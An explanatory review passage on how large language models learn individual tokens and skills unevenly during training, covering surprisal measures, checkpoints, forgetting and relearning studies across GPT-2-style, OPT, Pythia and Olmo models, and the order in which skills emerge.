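# Uneven learning in large language models: what is learned quickly, what is relearned, and what is learned and then suppressed

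## How a language model learns from text and how its learning of one example is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. During training, a computer runs the network over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the words that come next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make later predictions slightly better. The average error over enough text falls smoothly, but the error on a single word in a sentence often changes unevenly. A prediction can become accurate early and stay that way, become accurate, get worse and then recover, or stay accurate for a while before a different prediction replaces it for the rest of training.

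Uneven learning is the general name for these patterns, which include forgetting, relearning and suppression. Forgetting is a lasting rise in the model's error on something it used to predict better. Relearning happens when that prediction recovers. An ability is suppressed when the model once showed it and no longer does. A suppressed ability may be erased, meaning the weights no longer store it, or hidden, meaning the weights still store it but the output does not express it.

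The patterns matter because most people who use or study a model have only its final weights and some average scores, which are weak evidence of what it has learned. A better understanding of how networks reach their final weights would let someone predict, before running any test, whether a model has learned two-digit addition or whether a planned training run will produce that skill. Such predictions need evidence about particular abilities and when they form, and a falling average loss provides very little of it.

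### Next-token prediction and surprisal

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a finite list called the vocabulary. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained small English models with a vocabulary of 50,004 tokens, so at every position in a text their models output 50,004 probabilities that add up to one. In this kind of work, an example is usually one token in its context. One example in the paper comes from a text about software named fastlane. The context ends with "handles tedious tasks so fast" and the token to predict is "lane". A reader who had missed the product's name would expect a full stop instead.

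Surprisal measures how poorly a model predicted a token. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, and is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits, so each additional bit corresponds to half the probability. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,004 tokens has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits on every token, which is the chance level from which learning starts.

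The surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, because the passage's probability is the product of the token probabilities and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The sum is very nearly the number of bits a compression program would need to store the passage with the model's help. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to measure memorisation.

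Papers report surprisal under several names. The training loss is surprisal averaged over tokens, usually with natural logarithms, which makes one unit of loss 1.44 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 32 is 5 bits per token. Tokenizers split text differently, so per-token figures are hard to compare across model families. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem on some tests by dividing an answer's total surprisal by its length in bytes.

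Two cautions apply to all of these measures. The best attainable surprisal is seldom zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Chang and colleagues also point out that a model can reach the same surprisal on a token at two points in training through different internal processes, first predicting the token because it is common and later because it fits the meaning of the passage.

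### The training step and what an average hides

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, computes the average loss over all its tokens, and works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

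Common optimizers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, with the same aim. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters (weights) on batches of 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or 4,194,304 tokens per step. At that rate, pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 million steps.

The network computes a raw score for each item in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token that occurred had probability P, the gradient for that token pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − P and pushes every other score down in proportion to that item's own probability. A token predicted at 0.99 therefore has almost no effect on the weights, while one predicted at 0.01 has a large effect. All predictions share the same weights, and each training step follows the average of their gradients, so a step does not necessarily make every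 token that occurred more likely.

Suppose that between two points in training the predictions on four tokens change as follows.

| Token | Surprisal before | Surprisal after | Change | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 bits | 5 bits | −3 | 1/256, then 1/32 |
| B | 4 bits | 3 bits | −1 | 1/16, then 1/8 |
| C | 2 bits | 3.5 bits | +1.5 | 1/4, then about 1/11 |
| D | 3 bits | 3.5 bits | +0.5 | 1/8, then about 1/11 |
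| Mean | 4.25 bits | 3.75 bits | −0.5 | |

The mean loss falls by half a bit, which would look like steady progress on a chart, even though two of the four predictions get worse and token C loses nearly two thirds of its probability. The loss on a typical token moves up or down by 1.5 bits, three times the change in the mean. Increases and decreases cancel more completely in an average over millions of tokens, so the loss curve can be smooth while the losses on individual tokens change a great deal.

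### Checkpoints and runs

To track how a model learns individual tokens, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at many points in training. They run the same test tokens through every checkpoint and plot each token's surprisal against training step to get its learning curve.

If a prediction worsens and recovers between two checkpoints, such a curve does not show it. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of public models designed for this sort of study. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which still uses them, each model has 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at ten steps spaced logarithmically from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Many other public models have sparser checkpoints. Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first stage, and those of SmolLM3 are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues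 steadily increased the interval from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million steps, which gave them 222 checkpoints per model, most closely spaced where change is fastest.

A run is one complete training of a model, with its own random starting weights and its own order of data. Repeating a run with new weights and a new order is the most direct way to check whether a bump in a learning curve is an accident. Chang and colleagues trained five models this way on the same 5.1 billion tokens. Each step used 256 sequences of 128 tokens, and a full run covered about 33 billion tokens, or more than six passes over the data. If a token's surprisal rises at the same stage in all five runs, the batch just before it cannot have caused the rise, because each run saw the data in a different order.

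The Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The comparison cannot show how a different data order would have affected learning. Anyone can identify the exact text a model trained on before a given checkpoint.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first, long stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict the next token of general text. Post-training then adapts the model, usually into an assistant. In most published accounts, it uses a small part of the total computation. For the recent Olmo 3 models, Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. They count all three stages as training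 of the base model.

Their post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example answers to requests. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers, a program checks them, and the updates raise the probability of the answers that pass. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus to follow the changes one stage at a time.

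The division of training into stages affects how to interpret a loss of ability. Chang and colleagues drew every pretraining batch at random from one pool of text, so a change in the kind of text can't explain why a prediction worsened partway through. The kind of text changes in midtraining and post-training, and the objective also changes in post-training. A model may then give a token less probability because the new training rewards a different style of answer.

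### Trained text and unseen text

Low surprisal on a passage the model trained on may come from a stored copy of that passage, from general knowledge of the language and subject, or from both. Low surprisal on new text of the same kind has to come from general knowledge, provided the text really is new. Web collections contain repeated text, so a passage set aside for evaluation may also appear in the training data. Chang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting with a deduplicated corpus and then setting aside a fifth of it for evaluation and testing.

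Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a request for 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or may be able to multiply. To separate the two, they use a larger reference model, trained on much more data, to stand in for general knowledge. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage as the number of bits that the model under study saves in encoding it, beyond those the reference already saves. If the reference needs 40 bits for a passage, the estimate is 15 bits when the model under study needs 25, and zero when it needs 45. The estimate depends on the choice of reference, and is too low if the reference has itself memorised the passage.

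In an invented language, the number of bits a model needs for a string if it knows only the rules can be calculated rather than estimated. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a language of 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Five of the categories always appear in a fixed order, and a token from the sixth comes either before or after them. A model that has learned nothing uses 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits on a six-token string. A model that has learned the rules perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, uses 1 bit for the position of the sixth category and log₂ 10 bits for each token, a total of 20.93. If the average over many training strings falls below 20.93 bits, the model must have learned something about those particular strings. A low figure for a single string is weaker evidence,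 because a model can give one string a high probability by chance. No equivalent figure is known for natural language, so studies of it rely on reference models or on text kept out of training.

"Forgetting" a trained passage can mean losing a stored record of it. The model has no such record of unseen text, so a rise in surprisal there means that its general predictions have shifted away from the token that occurred. Chang and colleagues add that this shift does not necessarily make the model worse, because the new predictions may fit text as a whole better even though they fit this token worse.

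### Measures taken from a learning curve

The oldest of the measures comes from developmental psychology, which defines a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children produce it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied this idea to 611 words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary. For each word, they averaged the surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in held-out text, at about 200 points in training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages. The word counts as acquired at the step where the curve has fallen halfway from chance surprisal to the lowest surprisal the model reaches on that word. They express the step as a base-10 logarithm because the model changes far more per step early in training than late. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) also uses surprisal on held-out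 text, with about 50 contexts for each of 609 words.

Curves for single tokens are rougher than curves for words averaged over many contexts, and an S-shaped curve cannot rise again after falling. Chang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve of 25 straight segments to each of a million unseen tokens in each of their five runs. An imaginary token's fitted curve might start at 15.6 bits, fall to 6, climb to 9, fall to 3.6 and end the run at 4.1.

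The token's age of acquisition is the step at which the fitted curve first crosses 9.6 bits, halfway between 15.6 and 3.6. If that happens at step 5,000, the age is 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. At 9.6 bits, the model assigns the token a probability of about 1 in 780, which is far less than half its best probability of 1 in 12. The measure doesn't capture what happens after the first crossing. Because the halfway mark depends on the token's own minimum, even a token that hardly improves on chance has an age of acquisition.

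Forgettability is the sum of all rises in surprisal along the fitted curve, each measured from a low point to the next high point. The age of acquisition does not capture these rises. The imaginary token's surprisal rises by 3 bits and later by 0.5, so its forgettability is 3.5 bits. Falls are not subtracted, so a token whose surprisal rises by 3 bits and stays there has the same forgettability as one whose surprisal rises by 3 bits and then falls back completely. Only the final surprisal, which Chang and colleagues take as the mean over the last quarter of pretraining, distinguishes the two.

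Variability late in training is the standard deviation of a token's surprisal over the same last quarter of training. It measures short-term fluctuation when the average has nearly stopped changing. Given the spacing of the checkpoints, it is calculated from about eleven values per token in each run. Variability between runs is the squared distance between the same token's fitted curves in two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs.

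Other studies count right and wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) studied networks that sort images into classes. They define a forgetting event as a change from correct to incorrect on one example between two consecutive updates, and a learning event as the reverse. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Checking every image after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up again in a batch. A network that answers right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right on six such checks has gone through two forgetting events. The count is a lower bound because it misses any error that appeared and disappeared between checks. It also covers only examples the network trained on, whereas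 Chang and colleagues measured forgettability on unseen text.

Toneva and colleagues call their yes-or-no definition of forgetting fairly crude, and for language models it can count tiny changes and miss large ones. Suppose a token counts as correct when it is the model's top choice. If its probability falls from 0.34 to 0.33 while another token's rises from 0.33 to 0.34, that is a forgetting event, even though the first token's surprisal has risen by less than a twentieth of a bit. If a token that was never the top choice falls from a probability of 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, its surprisal rises by 6.6 bits, but no forgetting event is counted.

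## Evidence that tokens and examples are learned at unequal speeds

### Forgetting in image and text classifiers

Some of the earliest measurements come from image classifiers. Toneva and colleagues trained networks on three collections of labelled images and counted the forgetting events for each training image over five runs. Images that the network learned and never forgot in any run made up 91.7% of MNIST (handwritten digits), 75.3% of a version of MNIST with scrambled pixels, and 31.3% of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

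The networks tended to forget the same images, and the forgetting counts from two runs with different random starts had an average correlation of 0.89. Toneva and colleagues also tried replacing the real weight updates with random ones, made by shuffling the gradients of a normal run. No image then had more than two forgetting events, so chance cannot explain why the networks forgot some images repeatedly. Many of those images looked unusual for their class. When the researchers gave false labels to a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, none of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, and the networks forgot them far more often than when they had their true labels.

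Images that the networks learned late also tended to be ones they forgot often, but the rank correlation was only 0.56. In another experiment, Toneva and colleagues split 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two random halves and trained a network on each half in turn, for 20 passes at a time. Accuracy on one half fell while the network trained on the other, although both halves came from the same source. Accuracy fell more steeply when a half consisted of images that networks had previously forgotten, but only slightly when they had never forgotten them.

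Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the same definitions to BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Of the training examples that BERT got right at some point, it later forgot about 3%. The same network without pretraining forgot about 10%, and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network, forgot about 78%. On a biomedical dataset, the three figures were 17%, 26% and 99%. The LSTM results are harder to interpret because it had a different design and trained for 100 passes over the data, each of which is another chance to record a forgetting event. Between the two versions of BERT, pretraining cut forgetting by about two thirds on the news dataset and one third on the biomedical dataset.

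Pretrained BERT performed much worse on rare classes. Tänzer and colleagues removed nearly all the sentences with a given label, and BERT needed at least 25 examples of the label before it began to predict it on new text. Its score levelled off at around 100 examples. With fewer than 25, it still fitted the training sentences, and tended to get them right earlier, but it did not learn to recognise the class in new text. Counting learning events on training examples can therefore make learning look fast when the model has learned nothing general.

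### One model trained five times

Chang and colleagues trained five language models, each with 124 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They tested the models on a million tokens, ten from each of 100,000 sequences held out of training.

The text these models generated roughly shows the order of learning. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps they repeated short common phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained the words "of the first". By step 10,000 they mostly wrote coherent sentences, though 10.8% of completions used the same three-word phrase at least three times. That share fell to 4.7% by the end of training.

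To describe this order more exactly, Chang and colleagues compared the language models with n-gram models, which predict a token by counting. A unigram model uses only the token's overall frequency. A bigram model uses counts of what followed the previous token, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four tokens. If a sequence never occurs in the training text, the n-gram model uses counts for a shorter one. At every checkpoint, the researchers computed the correlation between the language model's surprisals and those of each n-gram model. The correlation with unigrams peaked at about step 1,000, followed by the peaks for bigrams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams, in that order. A high correlation means that the two models tend to assign high or low surprisal to the same tokens, which can happen without the network containing a table of counts.

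After step 1,000, the correlation between the surprisals of any two of the five runs stayed above 0.95. The correlation was highest when the models matched the unigram frequencies, dipped as they approached the 5-gram stage, and then rose for the rest of training.

Chang and colleagues also compared whole learning curves by measuring the distance from a token's fitted curve in one run to every curve in another. In the median case, the same token's curve was closer than those of 99.93% of other tokens, which leaves about 700 closer curves out of a million. The distance depends partly on a curve's general height, so an easy token will match itself fairly well even if its bumps occur at different times. The correlations between runs for separate measures are more specific: 0.98 for final surprisal, 0.84 for age of acquisition, 0.79 for forgettability and 0.65 for variability late in training.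 If the model forgets a token in one run, it is therefore likely to forget it in another.

Forgetting and relearning appear most clearly in a small group of tokens. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were in the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal, which means that the model predicted them very well in the end despite large rises in surprisal on the way. In 92% of them, the fitted curve rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. If the two measures were unrelated, about 2,500 tokens out of a million would have met both conditions. The cut-offs exclude any token with a moderate rise or a middling final surprisal, so the count doesn't show how often relearning happens. Only 32 tokens had low forgettability and high final surprisal. The model had nothing to forget for most of these, because their curves hardly moved from their starting level.

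Chang and colleagues conclude that a sudden change shared by all five runs must depend on the state the model has reached, and they argue that some predictions can form only after others have. Their explanation also allows for the state of the optimizer. All five runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which could help determine when a change happens but cannot explain why one token's surprisal rises while another's falls.

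### What predicts early learning and what predicts forgetting

Chang and colleagues then tested whether simple properties of a text predict these curves. For each measure, they fitted a linear regression to the five-run averages for all one million tokens, adding six predictors one at a time. They started with the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data, followed by its 5-gram probability. The other four were the length of the context, how common the words in the context are, the variety of words found near the token in training text, and the token's part of speech.

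Frequent tokens also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities (the correlation is 0.63), so the researchers used only the part of the 5-gram probability that frequency does not predict. The table shows the share of the variance in each measure that the regressions account for.

| Measure | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
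| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Variability late in training | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Variability between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 28.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |

A token's frequency largely predicts when a model will learn it, and the other five predictors add almost nothing. Frequency explains only about a twelfth of the variance in forgetting, where the immediate context matters more. A model is less likely to forget a token that often follows the four tokens before it. A token's age of acquisition is almost unrelated to its forgettability, with a correlation of 0.14. Toneva and colleagues found a stronger link in images, though the two studies measured forgetting differently.

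Chance differences between runs account for little of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. Forgettability scores from single runs correlate at 0.79, which implies, by the standard formula for the reliability of an average, that about 95% of the variance in the five-run mean is repeatable. The six predictors explain 27% of the variance. Roughly two thirds therefore reflects stable properties of the tokens and their contexts that these predictors do not capture. Adding interactions between pairs of predictors raised the explained share by less than three percentage points, although more complex terms might explain more.

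Context length and position within a word had smaller effects. Longer contexts were associated with lower final surprisal, but also with more forgetting and more variability, both within a run and between runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that predictions from a very specific context generalise less well and are learned less robustly. Word pieces after the first reached low surprisal but had high forgettability. They include the curve for one such piece, the "lane" of "fastlane", among their examples of highly forgettable tokens.

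### Rising and falling tokens in models up to 175 billion parameters

The five runs cover only one small model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) had already followed individual tokens in six sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. These models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The paper used 102,350 test tokens from held-out books.

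For each token they divided its perplexity at every checkpoint by its perplexity at a chosen starting checkpoint, usually 10% of the way through training. They then fitted a straight line:

perplexity at checkpoint i ÷ perplexity at the start = α + β × (number of checkpoints since the start).

A token has an upward trend if the slope β is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level, and a downward trend if β is negative and significant. A token with neither trend counts as stagnated if its first and last perplexities are both within 5% of its average perplexity. Xia and colleagues describe upward tokens as forgotten, downward tokens as still being learned and stagnated tokens as already learned.

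They next took the tokens that one model placed in a category and plotted the average perplexity of those tokens in the other models.

| Model used to select the tokens | Trend in that model | Average perplexity of the same tokens in other models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | Stagnated | Also flat in larger models |
| 175 billion | Stagnated | Still falling in smaller models |
| 1.3 billion | Upward | Rose and then fell in larger models |
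| 6.7 billion | Upward | Rose in larger models, and fell again only in the 175-billion model |
| 175 billion | Upward | Mainly fell in smaller models |

The upward tokens were selected because they rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so their average must rise there, and some of that rise will be noise. But that noise would not reappear in the 175-billion-parameter model, so the shared rise is evidence of a common stage of training. The later fall suggests that a small model can stop at a point that a larger model gets past. Xia and colleagues found a similar reversal for whole passages of generated text.

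When they plotted these averages against each model's overall validation perplexity instead of computation, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. Models of different sizes therefore make similar predictions when their overall perplexity is similar. The exception was the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because their perplexity fell in larger models even at the same overall perplexity.

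Xia and colleagues did not identify what the upward tokens have in common. Neither part of speech nor position in the text distinguished them from other tokens, whereas the stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and continuations of words. The researchers also do not know whether the rise and fall comes from the data, the training objective or the optimizer. All the models were trained on the same data, so a peculiarity of that data could produce the same pattern at every size.

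The three categories cover only about 60% of the tokens. The other 40% have curves that are too irregular for the rule, and they can include tokens that the model forgets and then fully relearns. For example, a token whose perplexity is 10, 20 and 10 at three checkpoints has a fitted slope of zero, so it has no trend. It is not stagnated either, because its first and last values are about 21% below its geometric average of 12.6. On average, the perplexity of the unclassified tokens rose slightly and then fell in the three smaller models, while in the three larger ones it declined or stayed flat.

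### Four groups of tokens in Rho-1

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used a simpler rule that classifies every token. They took TinyLlama, a public model with 1.1 billion parameters that had already completed general pretraining, and trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and classified the token by how much the line rose or fell.

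| Group | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | Change of 0.2 or less, final loss at or below the average token's | 51% |
| Falling | Fall of more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rising | Rise of more than 0.2 | 12% |
| High throughout | Change of 0.2 or less, final loss above the average token's | 11% |

A change of 0.2 in loss, measured in natural logarithms, is about 0.29 bits, or a factor of 1.22 in probability. Only about a quarter of the tokens improved by that much over the 15 billion tokens of training, and about one in eight got worse. Many tokens in the two flat groups also fluctuated strongly. The names that Lin and colleagues gave the groups can be misleading. For example, they call the rising tokens "low to high", but a token whose loss goes from 5.0 to 5.3 belongs to that group even though its loss was never low.

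Xia and colleagues described tokens whose loss stays flat as already learned, but Lin and colleagues disagree. In TinyLlama, 62% of tokens stayed flat, and nearly a fifth of those had above-average loss. It makes little sense to call a token learned when the model has never predicted it well. Lin and colleagues think many of these tokens are inherently unpredictable. The flat groups also hide relearning. If a token's loss rises midway through training and then returns to its old level, its fitted slope is near zero, so it counts as low throughout.

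The shares apply to a special situation. TinyLlama had already learned a great deal before the first measurement, so the 51% could have become predictable at any time in its original pretraining. The kind of text also changed at the start of the experiment, unlike in Chang and colleagues' runs, and the new data mixture may have caused some of the rises.

Lin and colleagues then trained only on the 60% of tokens whose loss most exceeded their loss under a reference model trained on high-quality mathematical text. Average accuracy on nine sets of test questions, mostly in mathematics, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on all tokens. Much of that gain may come from the reference model's high-quality training text. When they repeated the experiment without such text, the improvement was at most 3.3 percentage points, on a slightly smaller group of tests. The larger gain is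 therefore weak evidence that the discarded tokens were useless for training.

### Repeated runs and other architectures in 2025 and 2026

Several later studies test whether the older findings depend on one design or one training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals.

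The runs behaved alike on average. Test performance began to rise after about step 1,000 at every size, and measures of linguistic information inside the models nearly reached their final values by about step 10,000. Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The researchers think the early peak is probably an artefact of untrained models all choosing the same wrong answer.

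A kappa of 0.5 is compatible with the correlations above 0.95 that Chang and colleagues found. A correlation over a wide range of tokens is high whenever the same tokens are easy or hard for both models, but the choice between two close options can depend on a very small difference in probability. Two trained models can therefore have almost the same surprisal across tokens and still give different answers to a large minority of questions.

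Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and lower final accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs by comparing the final models' probabilities. Someone who had trained only one of those runs could not have known it was unusual. Conclusions from the original OPT and Pythia releases carry this risk because they have only one run for each size.

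Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size to test whether training brings models together. They object to correlation as a measure of agreement. Two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly, so their predictions are nearly identical, but the correlation between their surprisals is close to zero because only noise remains. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for every token w in the vocabulary:

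KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) ).

It is zero when the two distributions p and q are identical, and grows as they move apart.

By this measure, agreement between runs changes direction twice. The models stay close to the uniform distribution they start with until about step 16. From step 16 to step 256 they become much more alike, as they all learn the unigram frequencies. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they move apart quickly, while their average loss continues to fall. They begin to use context during this period, apparently each run in its own way. After step 2,000 they slowly become more alike again, and runs of larger models do so faster. The smallest models end about as far apart as they started.

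The results of Fehlauer and colleagues support the early part of the account by Chang and colleagues, in which runs agree most at the unigram stage and less as they learn longer patterns. They only partly support the later part, in which the models converge on similar solutions. Runs converged on frequent tokens and function words, but on infrequent tokens they finished training further apart than they began. The test set had only 4,662 tokens. The learning rate was also still rising until about step 2,000, so the training schedule may partly determine where the phases begin and end.

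The n-gram stages have appeared in the same order across a wide range of models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also trained a transformer (the design behind GPT-2, OPT and Pythia) and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. In every case, the correlation between the model's predictions and unigrams peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the three architectures had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another. The stages therefore don't depend on the transformer architecture, and are more likely caused by the statistics of text combined with training in small steps.

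Michaelov and colleagues add that the match between a model's predictions and short n-grams weakens after its peak, and weakens more in larger models. A model therefore has to change some of its earlier predictions as it learns longer patterns. They also report that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together account for up to 98% of the variance between words in the probabilities a model gives them at a single checkpoint. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues explaining only 27% of the variance in forgetting, because forgetting is a property of a word's whole history.

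*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines individual tokens, with a published set of a million loss curves. The displayed curves are noisy, but each has a fairly short transition from a higher loss to a lower one, and these transitions happen at very different points in training. This is consistent with a smooth average loss made up of many separate changes. The displayed tokens were high-signal examples, five from each of ten periods of training, so they cannot show how many tokens are learned in one clear step. The S-shaped curves that the study fits to them also cannot represent relearning.

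These newer studies mostly analyse small models or models first released in 2023. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten training runs of 7-billion-parameter models, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public, so most of the evidence that uneven learning repeats from run to run comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

### When a change in surprisal is a change in learning

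All the token-level results depend on treating lower surprisal as learning and higher surprisal as forgetting. For a single token, this can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose that p is the true distribution of continuations after some context and q is the model's prediction. The model's average surprisal over many occurrences of the context is

average surprisal = entropy of p + KL(p‖q).

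The first term is the uncertainty in the language itself, which no model can remove. Only the second term measures the model's error. A test text usually contains a given context only once, followed by one token, so the learning curve for that token doesn't show the two terms separately.

The following invented context has three possible continuations. The early model assigns too high a probability to C, perhaps because C is a common word, and the later model assigns the right probabilities.

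| Continuation | True probability | Early model | Later model | Surprisal, early to later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 bits to 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits to 2 bits |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit to 2 bits |
| Average over many occurrences | | | | 1.75 bits to 1.5 bits |

The later model is better, and no further improvement is possible. But if the test text happens to continue with C, the curve rises by one bit, which adds one bit to the token's forgettability. If it continues with B, the curve stays flat even though the model has changed.

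One regression result from Chang and colleagues fits this account. Models learned tokens in common contexts slightly earlier and more stably, but reached higher final surprisal on them. Chang and colleagues suggest that common contexts allow more possible continuations, which raises the lowest attainable surprisal. If so, final surprisal in such a context is a poor measure of how well the model has learned it.

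Age of acquisition can also mislead because a tiny early improvement can count as very fast learning. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were among both the earliest 1% to be acquired and the 1% with the lowest 5-gram probabilities. For 96% of them, surprisal never fell more than 5% below chance. For most, surprisal reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps, while the model was learning word frequencies, and then rose and fluctuated for the rest of training.

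A flat perplexity curve can also hide a change in how a model predicts a token. The model may at first predict a common word such as "of" from its frequency, and later from grammar. The stagnated tokens in the OPT models were mainly words of this type. Their perplexity suggests that the output was stable, but the models could have completely changed how they produced it. Detecting such a change requires either a test in which the two methods give different answers or an examination of the network's internal workings.

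A rise in errors is easier to interpret on tests with one correct answer, because the uncertainty of language can't explain it. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the sensible choice between the two names is Mary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks performance on this task, called indirect object identification, across checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The model's accuracy in choosing between the names fell below chance early in training and later recovered. While it was getting worse at this task, the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

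## What is learned early, what late and what barely at all

How often a token occurs in the training text largely predicts when a model learns it. It is harder to tell when a model learns grammar, facts or skills, because each affects the predictions of many tokens and no single token's learning curve is enough to show it. Researchers instead test every checkpoint on questions written for one ability at a time.

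### A shared order across 91 tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, that different models share this order, and that models learn a composite skill after the simpler skills it combines. The curriculum is implicit because nobody arranges the training text to teach skills in that order.

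Their 53 simple tasks include copying a string, putting a letter in upper case, forming a plural, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic in two or three steps. The other 38 tasks are composite, meaning they chain simple operations. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model has to find the -ing form and put it in upper case. To turn "hola" into "olleh", it has to translate the word into English and reverse the letters. The models work out each task from the prompt, and only an exact answer counts as correct.

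The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families: Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. In their main analysis, they counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. They ranked the tasks in each model by when they emerged, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of models, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean over 45 pairs was 0.81. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 model. Two LLM360 models, one trained mainly on natural language and the other on much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

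Every model learned copying and simple pronoun reference early. Changes of case came next, then plurals and verb forms, then tasks that need outside knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late or not at all. Most composite tasks that involved reversing a word stayed at zero accuracy throughout.

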